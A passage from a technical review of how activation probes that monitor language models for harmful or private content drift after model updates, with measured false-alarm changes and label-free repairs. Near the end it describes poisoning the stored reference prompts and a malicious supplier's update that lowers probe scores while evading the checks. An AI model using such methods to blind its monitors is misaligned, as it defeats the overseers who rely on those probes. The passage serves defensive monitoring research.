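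Varshney's measurements on a small Qwen model fit this explanation. The cosine of 0.965 after simulated 4-bit quantization corresponds to a rotation of about 15°. If each class's activations were spread equally in all directions, that rotation would lower an AUROC of 0.95 by about 0.006, which is close to Duan's median losses.

Quantization can still damage some of a model's features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan ran the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the full-precision model, on activations from both the original and the quantized model, and measured how well each feature's activity matched. Features could degrade even when perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed stable. A quantized model that still predicts text well may therefore have lost something a particular probe needs, which may explain the big drops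 in a few quantization cells.

There is less evidence about pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights instead of rounding them. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission that tested a frozen probe for harmful prompts on compressed models. It found that a probe can keep its AUROC even if the model no longer refuses those prompts. At a fixed threshold, the probe also flagged fewer prompts after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. An operator who checks only AUROC after pruning could miss both problems.

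### Why probes for personal information are fragile

Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature. A probe for it has to detect specific details in otherwise similar text, and a model may represent these details along directions where activations vary little. The probe then needs large weights on those directions, so a small shift in activations along them changes its scores a lot. Rotation can also mix in variation from neighbouring directions where activations vary more, as in the earlier example of a non-round activation cloud.

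This explanation is plausible but untested, because Duan did not measure which directions moved. The prediction results support it weakly at most, since adding the geometric measures, which include how much activations vary between and within classes, improved the correlation by only 0.02.

Duan's other suggested cause is that two of the seven fine-tunes directly trained the model to handle personal information differently. This may contribute, but it can't be the main cause, because the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC under all three updates in a smaller set of cells that Duan used to test repairs. Those updates included safety training as well as privacy training. The harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter and lost more under safety training.

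Fine-tuning a model on a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for that behaviour. The refusal-compliance probes stayed comparatively stable even when the adapter's training data was about refusal.

### What happens when training continues

Adapters make a limited change to a finished model. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied the more drastic case of a model still in training, using small models that were either trained from scratch or continued from a 160-million-parameter model. In all three runs, the performance of probes fitted at one point in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps.

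A linear map plus an offset, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes' performance, so the information was still there. Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so rotation was only part of the change. Allowing the map to stretch and skew the space in 16 to 64 dimensions recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while changes in one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing.

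The matrix A was therefore far from a pure rotation. The evidence is thin, though, since Dingeto examined three pairs of models and only one pair was the same model at two stages of training. The other two pairs were separately trained models.

Continued training can also make information harder to recover, even with a refit probe. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made 64 chosen words easy to detect from its activations, and probes for them reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. Training then continued without that objective. Newly fitted probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000 steps. Probes on a model that never had the objective reached 0.77 to 0.79.

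The loss also occurred with new text from the original source, so the switch to different training text didn't cause it. Applying the extra objective at every tenth step preserved much of the gain. A model may therefore gradually lose information that its training doesn't reward it for keeping. Duan's refit results show little sign of this after adapter training, but they cover information that the models had learned through ordinary training.

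### Why the base-to-chat results look better

Published results, including Tsatsos's study, suggest that full chat tuning damages probes less than training an adapter does, even though it involves far more training. Shire and Kim found that none of 18 comparisons between published models met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Du and colleagues moved probes for true and false statements from Mistral-7B's base version to its chat version. On four test sets, the moved probes were between 0.16 points less accurate and 4.72 points more accurate than the chat model's own probes.

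The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Change to the model | Activation used | Task | Effect on the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Adapter on a chat model | Last token of chat template | Personal information | Big drops in 82% to 86% of cells |
| Duan | Adapter on a chat model | Last token of chat template | Harmfulness | Big drops in 50% to 54% of cells |
| Duan | Adapter on a chat model | Last token of chat template | XSTest | Big drops in 8% to 12% of cells |
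| Tsatsos | Base to chat or distilled | Mean of last eight tokens, plain text | XSTest | No big drops in 8 successors |
| Shire and Kim | Published model to a related one | Mean over the prompt or user message | Harmful requests | None of 18 stale |
| Das and Fioretto | Base to chat | Last token of prompt | Privacy violations | Lower accuracy at most layers |

The choice of task explains part of the disagreement. Duan and Tsatsos both used XSTest, and both found that most probes kept their ranking. Duan's test was probably easier, since Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt and Duan's probes started at 0.993, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for Tsatsos's. But both studies of privacy found that probes degraded. Task can't be the only factor, because Duan's harmfulness probes often dropped a lot, while Shire and Kim's probes for a similar task didn't drop.

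The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference either. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan counted all six layers equally, including some that an operator might never use. But Shire and Kim also looked at other layers. In their first set of model pairs, they applied a rule based on two of Duan's criteria to the layers where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The rule flagged only 1.9% of those layers, so ranking survived at nearly all layers, even where the threshold had failed.

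Duan's probes may also be more sensitive to fine-tuning because they use the last token of the chat template. The model uses that activation to choose the first word of its reply, so training it to begin its replies differently should change the activation directly. Averaging over the user's message would dilute the effect. Minder and colleagues' finding that chat-tuning concentrates many changes at template markers supports this idea. But Duan's last-token XSTest probes were stable, which is evidence against it. Shrivastava and Holtzman also moved last-token probes from base to chat models with good results on many questions, though they used plain text, so their last token wasn't a template marker. Duan's test on responses shows that the problem extends beyond one position, but not how a probe averaging over the user's message would have done.

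Narrow adapters may also harm frozen probes more than full releases do. A released chat model learns from a broad mix of tasks, while an adapter trained on one kind of reply can push all its activations in a similar direction. Shire and Kim's results give some reason to doubt this. On the model pairs they used to test repairs, which included their own fine-tunes, the frozen probe met a limit on AUROC loss, adapted from Duan's, without repair. However, some of these fine-tunes ran for as few as 25 steps, so they may have been too mild to cause the failures Duan saw. Full post-training can also harm frozen probes, as the gap between frozen and refit probes in *Fighting the Drift* shows.

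Duan also started from chat models, while most of the other comparisons started from base models. *The Base Case* suggests that this should have favoured Duan's probes, because updating an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updating a base model did. But that result may not apply here, because it concerns thresholds and Duan measured ranking.

No study in the table varies the token the probe reads or the type of update while holding the rest fixed, so their separate effects remain untested. Rerunning Duan's adapters with probes that average over the user's message would test the effect of the token. Testing the type of update would require a narrow adapter and a full chat release made from the same base, both tested with the same probe and prompts. Both experiments should include the personal-information task, since none of the studies that averaged over tokens included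 it.

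## False alarms at a fixed threshold after a model update

Duan and Tsatsos judged frozen probes mainly by AUROC. After a model update, AUROC can stay almost unchanged even though the probe, at its old threshold, raises many more false alarms or misses most harmful prompts.

### Why the threshold matters as well as the ranking

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all benign prompts. No operator could use those, because harmful prompts are usually rare and false alarms would far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that flags 1% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches 40 harmful prompts, so roughly 1 flag in 26 is correct. If the rates rise to 15% and 79%, the probe catches 79 harmful prompts but raises about 15,000 false alarms,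 and only about 1 flag in 190 is correct. Shire and Kim measured almost exactly these rates before and after one model update.

A threshold can also miss its target false alarm rate when only the prompts change, as Tsatsos's did on OR-Bench. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested methods for detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a linear probe with its threshold set this way flagged 19.8% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic.

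Updates also make thresholds unreliable in other security software. According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), retraining a detector tends to change its scores, which disrupts every system that relies on them. One score may trigger several actions, such as blocking at a 0.1% false-positive rate and raising an alert at 1%, so a single shift in the score can disrupt all of them.

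### How Shire and Kim tested frozen thresholds

Shire and Kim (November 2026) compared an older and a newer version of the same model. They trained a linear probe on the older version to detect harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the newer version without changing the probe or the threshold.

Their main measure is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. They say the probe "fails closed" if this ratio is at least 2, because it now blocks many benign prompts it used to pass, and "fails open" if the ratio is at most 0.5, because it has become more permissive than its operator intended.

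A cell is one pair of models on one dataset at one layer. The 18 headline cells come from 16 pairs, and each uses the layer and probe settings that worked best on the older model. Testing had two phases.

- **First phase:** Six pairs go from a base model to its chat version, and one goes from the base version of Llama-3-8B to that of Llama-3.1-8B. Every model received plain text, and the probes averaged over all tokens. All seven pairs used the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, and two also used WildGuardMix, which makes nine cells.
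- **Second phase:** Four pairs are new releases of chat models, and five are successive post-training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Chat models received their usual templates, and the probes averaged over the user's message only. All nine cells used WildGuardMix.

Different hardware can slightly change a model's activations, so Shire and Kim also ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU. The false-positive rates agreed to within 0.3%, so hardware can't explain large changes in that rate.

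### How far the false-positive rate moved

The table shows the results for thresholds at 1% and 5%. The detection rates are for the 1% threshold.

| Phase | Update | Dataset | False-positive ratio, 1% | False-positive ratio, 5% | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B, base to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 0.40 | 0.79 | −0.006 |
| 1 | Mistral-7B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.004 |
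| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.68 | +0.001 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.54 | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.54 | +0.004 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.004 |
| 1 | OLMo-2 7B, base to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.57 | +0.004 |
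| 1 | Llama-3-8B to 3.1-8B, base | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.37 | −0.004 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B to 3.1-8B, chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.84 | −0.001 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.004 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.001 |
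| 2 | OLMo-2, base to supervised | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.90 | +0.003 |
| 2 | OLMo-2, supervised to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.000 |
| 2 | OLMo-2, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Tulu 3, supervised to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −0.001 |
| 2 | Tulu 3, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.000 |

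The largest change came from Mistral-7B's base-to-chat update, which raised the false-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 from 1.01% to 15.12% while lowering AUROC by only 0.0058. (The table's ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) Detection improved in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm from a stale threshold there was extra false alarms.

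The opposite happened when Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2. False alarms nearly disappeared, but detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365, so the probe missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator might mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

The prompt format was the same for both versions, so it can't be the cause. The release also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back its attention reaches. Mistral's base model had the same configuration changes between versions 0.1 and 0.2, and the ratio there was 1.01. This suggests the configuration changes alone weren't responsible, but the evidence is weak because the base-model test used different data and plain text.

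The number of failures depends partly on the limits used to define them. Shire and Kim chose limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first scores, and in four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range of ratios across the random splits included 2. The largest changes fall well outside these limits.

The ratios are mostly smaller at a 5% target, where five cells failed closed and one failed open. The smaller ratios are partly due to the shape of the normal curve. In the earlier example, a shift of half a standard deviation raised a 1% rate to 3.4%. The same shift raises a 5% rate to 12.6%, a factor of only 2.5. A looser target is not necessarily safer, because the same shift adds more false alarms in total.

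Shire and Kim also tested whether each threshold missed its target false-alarm rate by more than the random choice of calibration prompts would explain. Two of the seven Aegis pairs did so at a 1% target, and six did at 5%.

Shire and Kim saw the same problem when they replaced the linear probes with small neural networks at the same layers. Seven of the nine first-phase cells failed closed, compared with eight for the linear probes.

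### Why the two phases are not comparable

Eight of nine cells failed in the first phase and three of nine in the second. Shire and Kim's results can't establish that moving from a base model to a chat model is riskier than updating a chat model, although *The Base Case* found this, because the phases differed in other ways. The input format changed, as noted earlier. The second phase also averaged over different tokens and used more benign prompts to set each threshold. Shire and Kim selected its pairs by a rule they had fixed in advance, which they had not done for the first phase.

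The input format also changed within some of the second-phase pairs. OLMo-2's base model received plain text, while its supervised version received a chat template. Llama-3.1's template adds a default system message that Llama-3's lacks, and Qwen2.5's has a different system message from Qwen2's. The OLMo-2 pair and the Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 pair are the only second-phase cells that failed closed.

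The choice of token can reverse the direction of a failure. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that used only the last token of the template. No cell failed closed, and three failed open: the Mistral chat update, the step from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 and the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. For Llama, the false-positive rate more than doubled when the probe averaged over the user's message and halved when it used the last token. They also chose a new layer and new settings for these probes, so the token may not be the only cause. Either way, an operator can't predict from the type of update alone whether a probe will become too strict or too lenient.

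### Predicting the change from benign scores

Earlier, a shift and a stretch of the old scores explained most of the large changes in false-positive rate. Shire and Kim call this calculation the two-moment model, because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. If these change from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, the model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

They fitted the model in the first phase after seeing the results, but in the second phase they wrote down their predictions before scoring any prompts. The model matched the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells (90%), compared with 46 for a version that allowed only a shift. This beat their target of 80%, but many of the cells had barely changed and were easy to match. The change is therefore predictable from the benign scores in most cells, though less reliably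 in the 22 that changed a lot, as the earlier figures showed.

### A check that needs no labels

Since the two-moment model only explains a change after the fact, Shire and Kim also built a label-free check for operators. It uses only the benign prompts that the operator kept from setting the threshold. It treats their scores as normally distributed and estimates the ratio as

G = (1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)) / (1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀))

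where T is the frozen threshold and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The numerator estimates the share of benign prompts above the threshold on the new model, and the denominator does the same for the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose benign prompts have a mean score of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −1.3. The threshold is 2.35 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.9%. After an update, the mean rises to −5.2 and the standard deviation to 2.3. The threshold is now 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate is 4.5%. G is about 4.8, so the operator should investigate.

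Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 first-phase cells, which cover many layers of each model. They measured each cell's real false-positive rate on separate prompts and called the cell damaged if the rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. About 103 of the 156 were damaged on an average split. The table compares the check with three alternatives.

| Check | What the operator needs | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
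|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's limits | Labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Label-free check (G) | Stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | Stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | Stored benign prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all of the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general test for a changed distribution, caught the most damage but also raised an alarm on almost half of the harmless changes, so an operator might soon learn to ignore it.

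Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as G. G should do better when the operator has few prompts, because it uses every score, while a count at a 1% target depends on a handful of them. With only 200 stored prompts, G did rank damaged cells above undamaged ones more accurately than the count did.

G is weaker when the damage is small. For Qwen2.5-7B's base-to-chat update, only about three layers were damaged on an average split, and the check caught one of them. It also doesn't measure detection, since it uses no harmful prompts, and it is only as representative as the benign prompts the operator stored. Whoever controls an update can also deliberately shift a probe's behaviour, so passing the check doesn't prove that the probe is working as intended.

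### Safe prompts that sound alarming

A probe's false-positive rate can stay stable on ordinary prompts but rise on harder ones, so Shire and Kim also ran the frozen probes on the safe prompts in XSTest. In six first-phase pairs for which they report both rates, the XSTest rate roughly followed the rate on ordinary benign prompts. The base-to-chat update multiplied the share flagged by 13.5 for Mistral, 6.2 for Gemma-2 and 1.3 for Qwen2.5.

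The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini did not follow this pattern. The false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by a factor of only 1.2, but the probe flagged safe XSTest prompts 2.2 times as often, with the prompt format unchanged. An operator who checked only ordinary prompts would have missed this. Operators should either include benign prompts that sound dangerous in their stored set, in about the proportion that real users send them, or measure the false-positive rate on such prompts separately.

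The probes also flagged more of XSTest's unsafe prompts after some of these updates. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the base-to-chat update raised the share of safe prompts flagged from 5% to 48%, and of unsafe prompts from 42% to 90%. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with equal spreads, their means were about 1.4 standard deviations apart before the update and 1.3 after. The probe was nearly as good at telling the two kinds of prompt apart after the update, and most of the increase in flagged prompts came from scores rising past a fixed threshold.

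Tsatsos saw a similar rise in false alarms on OR-Bench after distillation, but at the probes' default threshold, which isn't tied to any target false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim's results show that choosing the threshold carefully on the old model doesn't prevent the rise.

### Safety training compared with general training

Published updates differ in many ways, so Shire and Kim also trained their own. They trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B's base model for 25, 100 and 400 steps, using three datasets: the general Alpaca set, the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF set, and HH-harmless, a set of conversations for training harmless assistants.

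The next table shows the typical factor by which the false-positive rate missed its target, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. A value of 10 means the rate was typically ten times too high or too low. The last column covers all three training lengths and uses the probe's selected layer.

| Training data | Factor off target, 25 steps | Factor off target, 100 steps | Rise in detection rate |
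|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.4 | 4.6 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| HH-harmless | 13.6 | 6.7 | 0.21 to 0.38 |

Safety training changed the threshold's performance much more than general training did, with an error 5 to 7 times as large on the logarithmic scale at every training length. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side of activation space that the probe classifies as harmful. The movement along the probe's direction described earlier fits this interpretation, and HH-harmless produced the same pattern as PKU-SafeRLHF. But safety training also moved the activations further overall, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the movement's direction from the effect of its size.

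The error and the average movement of the activations were both largest after 25 steps for all three datasets, although Shire and Kim had predicted that more training would cause more damage. An operator therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe for the probe.

Shire and Kim ran each kind of training only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also found that some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from their own test data, although removing those prompts didn't change the conclusion. PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap, so it is the cleaner comparison with Alpaca.

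Even here, AUROC changed little, with a median change of about −0.009 across the nine runs, compared with −0.037 for Duan's LoRA adapters. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses after training models to refuse harmful requests, with average falls of 0.051 to 0.097 across layers. Shire and Kim's worst run, HH-harmless at 25 steps, lost 0.047, just under Duan's limit of 0.05, and one of its five probes lost 0.055, so their finding that no probe was stale only narrowly holds for that run.

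Shire and Kim don't explain the difference, because the studies differ in model, data, task and amount of training. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, since Bakker and Louizos saw a loss of 0.081 in a Qwen2.5-7B model after only 256 examples, while Shire and Kim's shortest runs used about 400. The task can't fully explain the difference either, because Bakker and Louizos tested their probes on XSTest, the dataset on which Duan's probes were most stable.

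The choice of layer probably explains little here, as with the published updates. Across all layers of the LoRA runs, the AUROC rule flagged only 4% of those whose false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

The second phase adds some evidence that last-token probes are more fragile, as suggested earlier. In that phase, the largest AUROC loss was 0.004 for probes that averaged over the user's message and 0.048 for probes that used the last token. The larger loss came from OLMo-2's supervised tuning, where the format also changed from plain text to a chat template. This evidence is not conclusive because the second phase tested published updates, not adapters.

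## Repairing a probe without new labels

An operator can often repair a misfiring probe with material saved from before the model was updated. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts takes the least effort. An operator can also re-estimate the means and standard deviations that scale the activations, map the new activations back into the old model's space, or refit the probe on the old labelled prompts. Shire and Kim tested the repairs that don't involve refitting on labelled prompts. They used the nine cells of their first phase and a target false-positive rate of 1%. In the table, a value of 1 means the false-positive rate was exactly on target.

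| Repair | Text the operator uses | False-positive rate divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Re-set the threshold | Fresh benign prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Flag the same share of traffic as before | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Flag the same share of traffic as before | Live traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
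| Re-estimate means and spreads | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Re-estimate means and spreads | Live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 9.8 on Aegis 2.0; 22 and 24 on WildGuardMix |
| Realign activations, Procrustes map | Stored benign prompts | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 cells |
| Realign activations, ridge map | Stored benign prompts | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 cells |

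### Re-setting the threshold

The operator runs the 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe and moves the threshold T to the lowest value that at most ten of the scores reach. The method uses only the order of the new benign scores, so it works however the update changed them. It also works for other kinds of probe. When Shire and Kim used small neural networks as probes, resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cells.

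The figures in the table are averages over many random splits of the prompts, so resetting the threshold once gives a noisier result. If T is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 benign prompts, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 stored prompts and the same 1% target, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After Mistral-7B's base-to-chat update, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts on Aegis 2.0, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on WildGuardMix, down from 71%. In the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

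The operator needs the stored prompts themselves, because the updated model has to process them again. *The Base Case* found that they also have to come from the same population as the prompts used to set the original threshold.

The stored reference prompts must also be protected from tampering. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts to a reference of 1,000, choosing the ones that scored highest after the update. At a 1% target, only ten prompts may score at or above T, so the planted prompts filled all ten places and T rose above every benign score. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Five planted prompts cut detection by ten percentage points in four of the nine cells.

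An operator without stored benign prompts might use live traffic instead. Suppose the old threshold flagged 14 of 1,000 prompts: 10 of the 990 benign ones and 4 of the 10 harmful ones. The operator could set the new threshold to flag 14 in 1,000 again. But if the next 1,000 prompts contain 50 harmful ones, these will make up most of the 14 flagged, and the threshold will be too high. In Shire and Kim's test of this case, detection on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 21% and 23%.

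Unlabelled scores can't show whether the model has changed or the users have. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous submission cited by Shire and Kim, studies probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

Resetting the threshold can also hide a targeted failure. Shire and Kim acted as a malicious supplier and trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten points even after a reset, without triggering the AUROC rule or the label-free check. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all eight of the stronger attacks that had cut detection by that much. They designed this test after scoring the attacks, and no attacker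 tried to get around it.

### Re-estimating means and spreads

The probe scales coordinate i of an activation as z = (h − m)/s, where m and s are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. Suppose an update turns h into a·h + c, with a positive a. The mean becomes a·m + c and the standard deviation a·s, so rescaling with the new values gives

(a·h + c − a·m − c) / (a·s) = (h − m)/s

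Restandardisation undoes any shift, and any stretch that acts on each coordinate separately, so the probe receives exactly the same input as before the change. It can't undo a rotation, because a rotation mixes coordinates.

In Shire and Kim's tests, correcting the means alone gave about 76% of the overall benefit on average. This estimate is uncertain because five of the seven model pairs showed no clear overall benefit. The anonymous study of compressed models mentioned earlier also corrected only the means, and recovered most of the detection its probe lost at a fixed threshold.

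The prompts used for the new estimates must contain the same mix of harmful and benign examples as the training set. With live traffic, the repair was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells, because traffic is almost entirely benign. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts subtracts a mean halfway between the two classes, but the mean of live traffic lies near the centre of the benign class. Subtracting that mean instead raises every score by about half the distance between the classes.

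In the earlier example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 had class means 1.81 standard deviations apart. The benign mean moves half that distance, about 0.9, toward the threshold. A threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean is then only about 1.42 above it, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to nearly 8%, even if the update changed nothing. At an AUROC of 0.97, roughly that of the WildGuardMix probes, the same calculation gives 16%. The rates that Shire and Kim measured on WildGuardMix were even higher, perhaps because benign traffic also varies less than a mixed set, so dividing by its smaller spread stretches the scores.

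An operator who kept the original training prompts can avoid the problem by restandardising on them. The operator could also use those prompts to refit the probe, though, so restandardisation is useful in fairly few cases.

### Realigning the activations

Realignment can undo a rotation between the two models' activations. The operator runs n unlabelled texts through both models and subtracts each model's mean activation. Let the rows of X be the old model's centred activations and the rows of Y the new model's, with row i in both coming from the same text. The operator then looks for a matrix that maps Y close to X.

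Ridge regression allows any matrix M but penalises large entries. It minimises

‖YM − X‖² + λ‖M‖²

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. With I as the identity matrix, the solution is

M = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹ YᵀX

The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises

‖YQ − X‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

To solve it, the operator computes the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The solution is

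Q = UVᵀ

A rotation doesn't change the length of any row of Y, so the objective expands to ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2·trace(QᵀYᵀX), in which only the trace depends on Q. The trace can't exceed the sum of the entries of Σ, and it reaches that sum when Q = UVᵀ, so this Q minimizes the objective.

To score a prompt on the updated model, the operator subtracts the new model's mean from the activation, multiplies the result by M or Q, adds the old model's mean and applies the old probe.

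For the ridge map, this is equivalent to training a new probe. If v is the old probe's weight vector on raw activations, the mapped probe's weights on the new model are

Mv = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹ Yᵀ(Xv)

The vector Xv contains the old probe's scores for the n texts, apart from a constant. Ridge realignment is therefore a regression that predicts the old probe's scores from the new model's activations. It uses these scores instead of labels, so it also copies the old probe's mistakes.

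Regression can also make a realigned probe miss its false-positive target even when the probe ranks prompts well, because regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. Suppose the predicted scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the old scores and 0.9 times their standard deviation. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean is now 2.59 above it, so the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

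Fitting the map on too few texts makes this worse. Shire and Kim fitted their repair maps on 1,000 stored benign prompts, but most of their models' activations have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. A ridge map fitted on 1,000 texts can use at most 999 directions of the new activation and discards everything outside them. A Procrustes map keeps the full length of the activation, but the data don't determine how it should rotate the other 3,000 or so directions. An operator should therefore use more texts than the activation has coordinates, which is practical because the texts need no labels.

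Shire and Kim had suspected that shrinkage was the ridge map's weakness, but their evidence is mixed. They also fitted the ridge and Procrustes maps on the probe's training prompts plus 1,000 harmful ones. With a weakly regularised probe, Procrustes gave the more accurate false-positive rate in six of seven pairs, as they expected. With the more strongly regularised probe they used elsewhere, Procrustes was more accurate in only two of seven. Their prediction of how much spread the realigned scores would keep was also wrong.

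### What realignment fixed

The best evidence for realignment comes from Duan, who tested repairs on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four tasks. The options, in increasing order of effort, were leaving the probe alone, label-free realignment, score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. For each cell, Duan recorded the least demanding option that worked. In 105 cells the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment fixed the other 111.

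| Task | Cells repaired, of 54 | AUROC on the original model | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | Not given for this test | Not given for this test |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | Not given for this test | Not given for this test |

Duan fitted the maps on prompts outside the test set. As controls, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation and with a map fitted on shuffled pairs, in which the two activations came from different texts. Both controls made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the two models' activations for the same text.

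The rule for success is lenient. A repair counts if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings the AUROC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass if realignment returned it to 0.90, but it could also pass if realignment lowered it further to 0.80. The figures for personal information and harmfulness are much better than the rule requires, but they summarise many cells and are the best results among the label-free repairs, so some individual probes may have recovered far less.

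Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift* found weaker results on the larger changes between post-training stages. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes, but it sometimes levelled off below the refit probe's performance and sometimes did worse than the frozen probe.

### Why Duan and Shire and Kim reach different conclusions

Duan recommends realignment as the default repair, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the false-positive rate off target. In their tests, no realigned probe was stale by limits adapted from Duan's, but no frozen probe was either, so realignment had no lost ranking to restore. With the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. The 27 cases were nine in each phase and nine of Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes.

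The two results are compatible because the probes had different faults and the researchers measured success differently. Many of Duan's probes had lost AUROC, which a map can restore by rotating the activations back. Duan's criterion for success does not depend on the threshold, so a repaired probe could have raised ten times the intended number of false alarms and still counted as a success.

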